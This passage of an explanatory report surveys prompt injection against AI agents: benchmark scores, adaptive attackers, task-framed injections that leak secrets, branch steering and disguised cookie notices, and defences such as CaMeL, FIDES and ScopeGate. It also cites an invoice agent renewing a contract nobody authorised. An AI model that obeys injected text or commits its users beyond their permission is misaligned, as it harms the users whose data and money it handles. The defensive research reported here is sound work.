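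Google had found the same pattern in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. SecurityBrief UK reported that defences from the wider research community worked well against basic attacks but much less well against adaptive ones. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains that the company makes its test attacks as strong as possible because weak ones reveal little. The attacks must also work on conversations the attacker hasn't seen.

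### The Gray Swan benchmark

Companies used to publish results that nobody could compare. VentureBeat pointed out that OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors and scored the model's resistance, while Anthropic scored successful attacks in several settings. Both companies now report results on the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which Gray Swan built with AI companies and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

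The attacks come from public competitions in which people tried to hijack leading models. Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept attacks that worked on several models. The scenarios cover coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. An attack counts as successful if it gets the model to do serious harm, such as sending out private data, deleting files or making an unintended payment.

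The main score is the probability that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts. The table shows results on the current version. Anthropic's set has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and OpenAI's has 1,810 attacks from the same competitions, so the two companies' figures are nearly comparable.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
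| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 27.0% | OpenAI |

Most of the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison had attack success rates between 24% and 53% within 15 attempts. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their protections against prompt injection, while rivals may have had such protections switched on, so the comparison doesn't favour Claude in that respect. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when operating a computer through its screen, where the rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and zero for tool use.

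Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, although Anthropic also found it more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. In October, Pogorelec (2026) reported a large improvement for Claude Haiku 5.5 in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*. Fable 5.2 has since replaced Fable 5.1 as Anthropic's top public model, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed its system card in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

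When Opus 5 came out in July, Anthropic reported attack success rates of 0.2% for a single attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, against 3.1% and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark then had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Gray Swan later added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the rates within 15 attempts rose to 4.8% for Opus 5 and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The new material was probably harder, since both models did worse. Opus 5's later test also let an older model take over some requests, which may have contributed to its increase.

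The benchmark is also a fixed set of attacks, although Gray Swan renews it. Models that the competitors attacked directly tend to score worse because people tailored attacks to them, so Anthropic leaves those models out of its comparison. This makes the comparison fair, but the published scores then only measure how models handle attacks developed against other models.

### From one attempt to many

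If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At Opus 5's original rate of 0.2%, this gives 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3.0%, but the measured figure was 2.0%. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because even a true rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%.

The formula fails because scenarios differ in difficulty, so extra attempts mostly add successes in scenarios that were already weak. If attacks work 10% of the time in 2 of 100 scenarios and never in the others, the average success rate for a single attempt is 0.2%. After 15 attempts, the attacker has a 79% chance of success in each of the two weak scenarios and no chance elsewhere, so the average is only 1.6%.

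The effect was larger for Opus 4.5, against which a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have been 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100, but The Decoder reports 33.6% and 63%. The average overstates the risk for users whose tasks are hard to attack and understates it for users whose tasks are easy to attack.

The setting can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. At least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. The same model received about 6,000 hostile emails in Fernando Irarrázaval's public challenge without revealing the secret.

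Small rates also add up over many users:

expected hijackings = tasks × share of tasks that meet an attack × attack success rate

If a company's assistants handle 10 million tasks a day and one task in 10,000 involves an attack as strong as those in the benchmark, the assistants face 1,000 attacks a day. At Fable 5.1's rate for a single attempt, about one would succeed. At GPT-5.6 Sol's original rate of 3.1%, 31 would. These traffic figures are hypothetical, because nobody knows how often real assistants meet attacks this strong.

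Successful attacks may also come all at once, because an attacker can test many emails privately, keep one that works and send it to thousands of people who use the same assistant. An average success rate of 0.1% could mean that every email has a small chance of working against each user, or that one email in a thousand works against nearly every user. The second case is far more dangerous, but the average is the same in both.

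### What happens when the attacker adapts

Anthropic also tests its models with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through search and training. In the coding test, Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan trains it on those scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the new models. In July, it succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5. Gray Swan has since built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

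| Model, with extended thinking | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The table gives the share of all attempts that succeeded. The stronger attacker succeeded in nine of ten attempts against Opus 5, which had seemed almost immune, and at least once in every scenario. Probes helped a great deal, but with 200 attempts the attacker still succeeded in all 40 scenarios.

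Fable 5.1's product includes a classifier that looks for dangerous hacking requests and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8. About 64% of the requests went to Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks were against that model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of the attacks on it succeeded. However, the classifier may have removed the most aggressive attacks before they reached Fable 5.1, and Shade had trained against Fable 5.1's predecessors.

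Anthropic calls this a "highly permissive threat model". An outsider usually doesn't know the exact task, and hundreds of failed attempts could attract attention. The test result is therefore closer to an upper limit on the risk than to a forecast of it. It still shows that a reassuring result can change quickly when only the attacker improves.

The same caution applies to the best-known result for Opus 5, that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with ten attempts at each. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* noted that this result holds only with auto mode on, which combines probes on incoming text with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Without safeguards, attacks worked in 11 of the 129 scenarios and in 3.7% of attempts. The smaller Sonnet 5 did better, at 0.93%, so more capable models aren't always more resistant.

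Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real ones, a perfect score would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. They aren't a random sample, and according to Anthropic's later system card, the attacks in its browser test came from work against Opus 4.7. Nobody had tailored them to Opus 5 or to auto mode.

### Attacks that look like part of the task

In *The Framing Gap* (August 2026), Rahman and Kim tested whether a model's resistance depends on how an attack presents its request. They gave a model a made-up secret, told it not to share it and asked it to summarise a web page. The page contained an instruction to send the secret elsewhere. No real data could leak, because the tools only recorded what the model tried to do.

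OpenAI's GPT-4o resisted all 200 attempts that openly instructed it to reveal the secret. When the page presented revealing it as a routine part of the task, the model leaked the secret in 40% of trials, and two of the wordings worked every time. Five of the six models in the study showed a similar gap, though the wordings that worked differed from model to model.

Removing the rule about keeping the secret barely changed the results, which suggests that the model had never connected the rule with what the page asked for, rather than overriding it. A broader rule against sharing the secret in any form cut the rate from 31.9% to zero. A longer list of forbidden behaviours without that general clause left it at 48.8%.

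An agent using a model trained with SecAlign still leaked the secret in 32.5% of trials, as expected from the shortcut described above. Keeping the web page in a separate channel from the instructions didn't help either, and the secret leaked in 38.8% of trials. The most dependable defences in the study, such as limiting where data could go, didn't rely on the model's judgement.

All six models in the study are old or small, and the researchers gave each one a single step to act. The effect was also erratic, since thirteen other framings they wrote failed in all 130 trials. All 48 attempts against the ChatGPT product failed too, although the researchers couldn't tell which part of the product was responsible. We can therefore infer little about Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra from the study's percentages.

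The pattern still matters because it is consistent with better evidence on newer models. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attacker also used plausible emails rather than open commands to mislead Claude Sonnet 4.6. A test full of obvious injections would have missed both problems.

### The cost of false alarms

A detector has to catch attacks without blocking so many legitimate emails that the assistant becomes useless. In Rahman and Kim's study, a dedicated detector caught all the reworded attacks with no false alarms. However, the researchers hadn't designed those attacks to fool it, and the test was too small to show how it would perform on millions of ordinary emails.

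Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails. If 100 of a million emails were attacks, it would catch 99 of them and flag 9,999 harmless emails. Only about one flagged email in 100 would be an attack. If the platform asked the user about each one, the user would soon learn to click "allow".

Harmless emails often contain instructions too. Ana's message might say "book the Thursday flight before the price goes up", and a hotel might ask guests to reply with their arrival time. A detector trained to flag commands and urgency could block both messages.

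Published results rarely show how much these defenses interfere with legitimate tasks. The prompt injection section of Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 reports how many attacks the probes stop, but not how many harmless tool results they flag. OpenAI trains Astra to keep completing legitimate tasks while it resists attacks, but the 8.5% figure measures only the resistance. A company could lower its attack success rate by making its assistant more cautious about all tasks, and the benchmark score alone wouldn't reveal the change.

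Filters can also interfere with one another. The classifier that passed Fable 5.1's coding requests to Opus 4.8 was meant to prevent hacking, but it also redirected about half of the coding runs in the Gray Swan benchmark. Under the stronger attacker, it sent most of the work to Opus 4.8, the more vulnerable model. Anthropic says it is working to improve how its classifiers interact.

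## Can the plan be fixed before untrusted text is read?

With both training and filtering, the same model still reads a stranger's email and chooses which tool to call. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the job between two models. A privileged model plans from the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. A malicious email may still manipulate the quarantined model, but that model can't send or delete anything.

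### Two models and a controller

Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, carries material between the two models. If the user asks for a summary of their latest email, the exchange goes like this:

1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it and stores the text under a name, $VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
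3. The privileged model tells the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

The privileged model handles only the names. As an exception, Willison allows the quarantined model to return a choice from a fixed list, such as "urgent" or "not urgent", because code can check that the answer is on the list.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is hard to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. A user who pastes a stranger's text into the request also bypasses it.

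Two years later, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out a weakness he had missed. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in the meeting notes. Text injected into the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then follows its original plan and sends the document there without ever seeing the address.

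### How CaMeL runs a request

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL to close this gap. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) calls it the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. CaMeL works in four steps.

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, written in a restricted version of the programming language Python. It does this before anything fetches an email or a web page.
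2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls. Where the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter has the quarantined model extract it in a set form, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter labels every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, the labels record where a value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
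4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that looks at the inputs and their labels. The policy may let an email go to a known address, for example, and require the user's approval for an address that came from the notes.

In CaMeL, a label called a capability describes a piece of data, and a separate policy decides what the program may do with that data. This differs from Hardy's capability, which let its holder use a file.

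For "book the flight Ana suggested in her email", the program might look like this, with `ask_reader` standing for the quarantined model:

```python
emails = search_mail(sender="Ana", topic="flight")
choice = ask_reader("Which flight does Ana suggest?", emails, FlightAndDate)
offer  = search_flights(choice)
busy   = read_busy_times(choice.date)

if clashes(offer, busy):
    tell_user("Ana's flight clashes with your calendar.")
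else:
    book(offer)
    pay(offer.airline, offer.price)
```

This program has no line that opens the user's passport scan or sends an email, and a hostile message can't add one because the privileged model finished writing the program before the search began. In the ordinary tool-call loop, the model would have chosen each step after reading the result of the previous one.

Outsiders can still affect the values in the program:

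| Value | Who can influence it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `choice` | Ana, and anyone whose text she forwarded | The wrong flight or date |
| `offer` | The same people and the travel company | A higher price or a different airline |
| `busy` | Anyone who can put an event in the calendar | A false clash, so the assistant doesn't book |

Ana is meant to influence the choice of flight, so whoever chooses the policy for CaMeL to enforce faces the same dilemma as with Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's check on sensitive values. A strict rule blocks the booking the user asked for, and a loose one can let the wrong flight through.

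The false clash instead changes which part of the program runs. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. The attacker can only steer between steps that the program already contains, which limits the damage here to a missed booking. The attacker could do more damage if the program had a riskier second branch.

### Information-flow control in FIDES

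CaMeL plans everything in advance. Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), keeps the usual loop but controls what the model sees between calls. Information-flow control labels data by origin and sensitivity and enforces rules on where it may go.

Each piece of data in FIDES can carry a list of people who may read it and a list of people who could have written it. When the assistant combines two pieces, x and y, the new labels are

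readers(xy) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(xy) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

Suppose only the user and Ana may read Ana's email, and only the user and their manager may read a calendar entry. Then only the user may read a note that draws on both, and everyone who could have written either source counts as a possible author of the note.

With these rules, one untrusted email would make the whole conversation untrusted and block most of the useful tool calls after it. FIDES therefore hides a result in a named variable whenever showing it to the planning model would lower the conversation's level of trust. Trusted results stay visible, so the model has more information than if FIDES hid every result.

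The planning model can also query an isolated model about a hidden variable and restrict the form of the answer. For example, a user might want the last three emails checked and a meeting set up if any sender requested one. The isolated model returns only true or false to the planning model. If the answer is true, the isolated model puts the meeting details into another variable, which goes to the calendar tool without the planning model reading it. A hostile email can still cause an unwanted meeting, but a true-or-false answer cannot convey an instruction to forward the mailbox.

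FIDES then checks each call against two main rules. A consequential call has to come from trusted data, and information may go only to people allowed to read it. The second rule limits leaks even if hostile text has influenced the call. Developers can loosen the first rule for particular inputs, so that a message's recipient has to come from a trusted source but its text doesn't. For Ana's flight, a developer could accept a flight number from an untrusted source but still require the payee to come from a trusted one.

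### What the proofs cover

CaMeL's fixed plan provides a guarantee called control-flow integrity. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) define it as confining the agent to a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, "such as tool or environment descriptions". Costa and colleagues also assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy. Neither guarantee covers tool poisoning, because the planning model reads the tool descriptions before it plans. A platform has to review and pin these descriptions before it can rely on either guarantee.

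For FIDES, Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the user's data that look the same to an outsider and differ only in their secrets. Let g be the combined effect of the tool calls in one run. Then

if d₁ =ʟ d₂, then g(d₁) =ʟ g(d₂)

where =ʟ means "looks the same to an outsider". In other words, the same calls on different secrets must leave the same visible traces, so no call can copy a secret into an outsider's view.

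The proof doesn't cover what an outsider learns from the choice of calls. If the assistant emails Ana only when the user is free on Thursday, Ana can learn something about the user's calendar from receiving the email, even if the text doesn't mention the calendar. A stronger property, noninterference, would rule this out, but Costa and colleagues found it too restrictive because, after any call that may read something secret, it would essentially ban all calls that outsiders can observe. Their proof also treats the model as deterministic and leaves out clues such as timing. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) adds that the theorem applies to one specific agent loop, so a developer who restructures the loop can't assume that it still holds.

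CaMeL-style labels can have the same gap. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the example of a program that branches on an answer drawn from private notes. The labels follow the data but not the branch, so the program's next action reveals what the notes contained.

None of these proofs guarantees that an answer is true. Costa and colleagues point out that an email can still make the isolated model write an empty summary, which the assistant will send to the right person. If Ana's email gives a false fare, the assistant can follow its plan perfectly and still book a bad flight.

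### Six patterns and the work they rule out

Some products don't need a general-purpose assistant and can use simpler protection. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six designs. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, so each design prevents the agent from doing some kinds of tasks.

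| Pattern | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Work it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list and never sees the results | Text in results can't reach the model | The model may pick the wrong action | Anything that isn't on the list or requires reading a result |
| Plan then execute: the model lists its tool calls first | Results can't add a call | Results can change what a call contains, such as the text of an email | Tasks whose next step depends on a result |
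| Map-reduce: a separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer | One document can't affect how the others are read | A document can misrepresent itself | Tasks that require reading documents together |
| Two models | Untrusted text can't reach the planner | Extracted values can be false | Plans that depend on free text |
| Code then execute: the plan is a program, as in CaMeL | Results can't add a step | False values, and steering between branches | Steps the program didn't foresee |
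| Context minimisation: the software drops the user's wording before the model writes its reply | A hostile request can't shape the reply | Retrieved data may still contain an injection | Replies that take up details of the request |

One case study by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues is a booking assistant. A hotel's description might contain instructions to always book that hotel, or to choose an expensive suite when the user wanted a simple room. They recommend making the plan first and having an isolated model rate the hotels. The hotel can still inflate its own rating, but it can't make the assistant book a room that falls outside the plan.

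They also suggest giving the assistant a calendar's free times without event descriptions, as the flight program above does with `read_busy_times`. The user loses almost nothing, because the assistant can check whether a meeting overlaps with a flight without reading its description. A false event can still block a booking, but its text can't reach any model.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers mostly test these designs on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. It pairs these tasks with attackers' goals hidden in the data that the tools return. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o. The table gives the number of successful attacks after they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, averaged over the four settings.

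| Design | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary loop with policies | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES without policies | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 50% |

The policies stopped every attack with or without FIDES, but FIDES helped the agent complete more tasks under them. Costa and colleagues report that it completes 8% more than the ordinary loop under policies. Compared with the unprotected loop, the completion rate of FIDES with policies was 34 percentage points lower. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, used the hidden variables better and raised completion on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

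The zero also depends on good labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, but a real platform has no list of attacks to work from. In one banking task, the assistant had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious payment. It could see dates and amounts, which were labeled trusted, and it changed the password because one amount was large. This broke no rule, but in practice anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount.

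To test CaMeL, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo to teams of agents in which one agent assigns work to the others. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models and used no policies, so the test measured only the effect of fixing the plan. The average attack success rate for one attempt fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. With GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, it fell from 36.1% to 0.5%.

CaMeL also lowered the agents' completion rate on a separate set of 112 professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so it may shrink as models get better at writing programs.

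Every attack that still worked passed from one agent to another. One agent read a hostile web page and included some of its text in a message to a second agent, which treated the message as its user's request and planned accordingly. Each agent followed CaMeL's rules, but the message didn't carry the label marking that text as untrusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data separately, which stopped all 949 attacks on every model but lowered completion on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points. Ilia Shumailov, one of those colleagues, had also worked on CaMeL.

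AgentDojo is no longer much of a test for the best models. Without CaMeL, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, and 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5. The benchmark's attacks are also fixed in advance. The better argument for CaMeL is that its main guarantee doesn't depend on how an attack is worded, because the planning model never reads the attack.

That argument applies only to the full design. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified version, which kept the ordinary agent and checked its commands against rules drawn from the user's request. Across five models, with 200 attacks on each, the researchers found no clear reduction in successful attacks. They say this result doesn't apply to CaMeL itself.

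### When the next step depends on what the assistant reads

A fixed plan fails when the assistant has to learn what to do along the way. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to fetch sales figures from an address the company has retired. The error message includes this information, but the plan still contains the old address, so the agent can only repeat the failed call. Debugging is even harder with a fixed plan, because each test result determines what to look at next.

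*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks of this kind. Each requires the agent to change its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53.3% of the tasks when there was no attack, and 37.8% of attacks on it succeeded. With CaMeL, no attacks succeeded, but GPT-4o completed none of the tasks. Both rates were also zero with CaMeL for the other three models in the main comparison.

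Li and colleagues chose only tasks that a fixed plan can't handle, so CaMeL's score of zero doesn't mean that it is useless for everyday work. AgentDojo is skewed the other way, with only 6 of its 97 tasks needing a changing plan by Li and colleagues' count. Costa and colleagues use a broader definition, under which about 20 tasks depend on the data. We don't know which benchmark is closer to what people ask their assistants to do. A fixed plan works well for the flight request unless the flight is sold out or Ana's email refers to options in an attached spreadsheet.

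A program can handle some unexpected situations if it includes more branches. Foerster and colleagues tried this with agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model had no access to the screen, so it wrote branches for what might appear. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The agents achieved up to 57% of the performance of leading models that ran without this protection.

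The extra branches also gave attackers more options. Nearly any plan for using the web has a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the researchers disguised an advertisement as one. The agent clicked it, as its plan told it to, and went to the attacker's site. Having a second model check the screen makes such tricks harder, but the system then relies again on a defence that works only some of the time.

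Xiang and colleagues would let the plan change under supervision. A model would judge each proposed change but see only a structured description of it, not the web page or email that prompted it. They accept that this gives up a complete formal guarantee. *Trident* (2026) uses three models for tasks with changing plans and asks the user about ambiguous cases. Some compromise like this seems unavoidable for a coding agent, since a plan that can't respond to a test result isn't much help.

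### Who writes the policy?

Even a good plan needs a policy, and a general policy can be both too strict and too lax. Xiang and colleagues show this with a CaMeL rule for payments in AgentDojo. Roughly, the recipient must come from the user's own request and be allowed to see the payment details. If the user asks the assistant to pay a bill sent from a certain email address, and the account to pay is in the bill, the rule blocks a legitimate payment. If the user asks to pay Joe back for some flowers, and the assistant looks up the price online, a hostile page can raise the amount, and the rule still allows the payment because Joe is the right recipient.

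The choice of policy can matter as much as the system that enforces it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two policies on AgentDojo using the same model and enforcement software. With the FIDES policy, the agent completed 33.2% of tasks and 0.6% of attacks succeeded. With a policy that had separate rules for individual actions and inputs, the agent completed 62.5% of tasks and 0.9% of attacks succeeded. Most users would probably accept that trade, though the second policy requires someone to write more detailed rules.

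How many tasks an agent completes also depends on whether it can get approval for exceptions to the policy. *Flowsh* (2026) applies information-flow control to the commands an agent runs on a computer. It completed 88.2% of a set of knowledge tasks when it could get exceptions approved, and 58.8% when it had to block every violation. Newer systems are designed to need fewer exceptions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) shows the planning model the labels and policies in advance, so that it can look for a plan that complies. With OpenAI's o4-mini, this cut approvals on AgentDojo from 36.8 to 19.2, while task completion fell from 75.7% to 73.2%. *APPA* (2026) instead uses ordinary software to search for a permitted way to continue after a policy blocks a call.

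Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's users have to specify policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, wrote that asking this of ordinary users made him "deeply nervous", and hoped for good default settings instead. A default could reasonably allow only the user to name a new payee, but it couldn't allow Ana to choose this flight and not the next one, because the user grants that permission in a single typed sentence.

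## Who should decide whether a tool call is allowed?

A user who types "book the flight Ana suggested" has permitted one payment, but the assistant usually gets a payment tool that can pay anyone. A person or program has to decide whether a particular call, such as €290 to Airline A, is what the user wanted. Without that check, any call the model writes is executed, even if a hostile email influenced it.

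### Access to a tool and permission for one call

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines what happens between the model's request and the action in three software kits: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, which developers use to build agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three let the developer choose which tools the model gets, but none checks by default whether the values in a call are allowed.

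LangChain finds the tool the model named, usually checks that the inputs have the right form, and runs it. LlamaIndex works similarly. Stripe's kit also has a fixed list of permitted actions and is bound by the limits of the developer's access key, but within those limits it passes on whatever amount and customer the model supplies. In a demonstration with a simulated shop, LangChain carried out a call that redirected the shop's income to an attacker's account, because the account number was a valid input.

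Developers can add their own checks to all three kits, so these findings apply only to the default settings. The audit also covered only public code, and Stripe's servers may run additional checks.

Mellafe Zuvic then built ScopeGate, ordinary code that sits between the model and its tools. Suppose its policy lets the flight assistant pay Airline A or Airline B up to €300, and the model issues a call to pay Airline A €290. ScopeGate makes five checks on that call.

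1. Scope: the policy must cover the payment tool. A tool that isn't listed can't run.
2. Authorisation: Airline A must be on the list of approved payees. A stranger's account fails here.
3. Money: the amount must be an ordinary number between 0 and 300.
4. Idempotency: the application, not the model, must have supplied a code that identifies this payment, so that a repeated request doesn't charge the user twice.
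5. Default: ScopeGate refuses any call that hasn't passed every check, including when the checking code itself fails.

The third check is easy to get wrong. An early version refused only amounts above the ceiling, so it let through a special value meaning "not a number", which never counts as larger than anything.

ScopeGate stopped all 48 prewritten unauthorised calls. It also stopped all 29 that an AI attacker produced in 40 rounds, although the attacker learned the reason for each refusal. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in the control test. These tests are small. Comparing a payee with a list should work every time, but deciding what belongs on the list is harder.

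A payment can also pass every check and still be wrong. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be permitted, but nobody authorised the agent to commit the company to a new contract.

### Limiting what an agent can do at once

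The privilege-drop rule that David C passed on avoids judging individual calls:

authority after reading = the lower of the model's current authority and the writer's

*ClawMMU* (2026) traces this idea to a policy that Biba described in 1977, under which any program that reads untrusted data becomes untrusted itself. The paper applies the same rule to an assistant's saved memory. If the assistant saves a note based on a stranger's email, the note still has only the stranger's authority when the assistant reads it a month later. Otherwise, an attacker could plant instructions in memory and wait for the next session, when the assistant has its full privileges again.

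Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is more permissive than the privilege-drop rule, which would block the payment for Ana's flight. An agent may have at most two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

Willison's three conditions for data theft are similar to Meta's three properties, but Meta's third property also covers purchases and deletions. An agent that needs all three of Meta's properties must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

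One of Meta's examples is a travel assistant that reads the web and has the user's private information. Meta would have it ask the user before any reservation or payment, and open only web addresses from trusted sources. Meta counts this as an agent with two properties, but the assistant still books and pays once the user approves. The protection therefore depends on the user's attention, and Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning.

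Another of Meta's options is to let an email agent read messages only from trusted senders, such as close friends. Ana would count as trusted, but she might forward text written by a stranger.

A platform can also isolate tools from one another. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which one agent has full access to every tool and all data. An attacker who takes control of that agent has the same access. IsolateGPT, which Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner designed with Wu and colleagues, instead runs each app separately and controls the messages between them. This prevents cases like AMZPRO's, in which one plugin's description changed the language of an unrelated conversation.

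Ana's flight number still has to get from the mail app to the travel app, and attackers can use such messages too, as they did against teams of CaMeL agents. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao therefore separate messages from permissions. An agent can send another agent any text. It can also pass on a permission it holds, but only for the same action and with no more time or uses than its own. In their banking example, a permission to pay lasts 30 seconds and covers one call.

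The system also limits repeated attempts. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8 and loses 30% of its current score whenever the system refuses a request. After three refusals in a row, the score falls to about 0.27 and the system withdraws all the agent's permissions. This would cut off an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts early on, but it would also cut off a legitimate agent with a badly written policy.

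### Checking where data and money go

OpenAI applies a narrower control in ChatGPT. It looks for a source, which is a way for an attacker to influence the model, combined with a sink, which is an action that is dangerous in the wrong context. Its Safe Url system is designed to detect when the assistant is about to send a third party information it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and has the agent try another way. OpenAI uses the same mechanism for page visits in its Atlas browser and searches in Deep Research.

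This control would have addressed the last step of an attack like EchoLeak, in which an image address carried the stolen data. But OpenAI's March 2026 post gives no detection rate, so we can't tell how often the control misses a leak. Because the control targets data leaving the conversation, it also wouldn't necessarily prevent an unwanted ticket purchase.

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) describes a system that checks the destination of a payment or message without first having a model plan the task. The system relies on the difference between typed fields and free text. An email's sender arrives in a field meant for addresses, while an attacker's instruction usually arrives in the body. The assistant may therefore reply to an email from Ana, because her address is in the sender field. If the body of her email asks the assistant to send an itinerary to another address, the system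 refuses unless the user named that address or an exception applies.

In tests of three models on AgentDojo's four settings, with 2,847 attacks in total, the average attack success rate fell from 30.5% to zero, while the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell only from 54.0% to 52.2%. The attack success rate was 0.6% when the attacks were written by a model trained for the purpose.

These results should be discounted somewhat, because the system also deletes suspicious text before the model reads it, and one of its deletion rules matches the exact template used in AgentDojo's standard attack. But on one model, the destination check still stopped every attack with deletion turned off, so the absence of successful attacks doesn't depend entirely on that rule. The three models tested are small or old, and the attacks generated by the trained model weren't adapted to this defence.

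The guarantee also assumes that attackers write only free text, but a dishonest travel company could put its own account number in a typed field. The check does not cover the content of a message to a permitted recipient, so a passport number could still go to Ana.

### When a model writes the rules

Fixed rules can't anticipate every request. Progent, a system from 2025, lets developers write rules about which tools an agent may call and with which inputs, and a model can also draft these rules from the user's request. Tsai and Bagdasarian likewise proposed in 2025 that each task should get its own policy. A policy for Ana's flight could allow one booking and no emails.

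Lim and colleagues tested Progent with each agent's own model writing the policies. The average attack success rate fell to 3.1%, but ordinary task completion also fell, from 54.0% to 43.7%. Attacks that other researchers had optimised to beat Progent succeeded 10% to 12% of the time. A stronger model might have written better policies.

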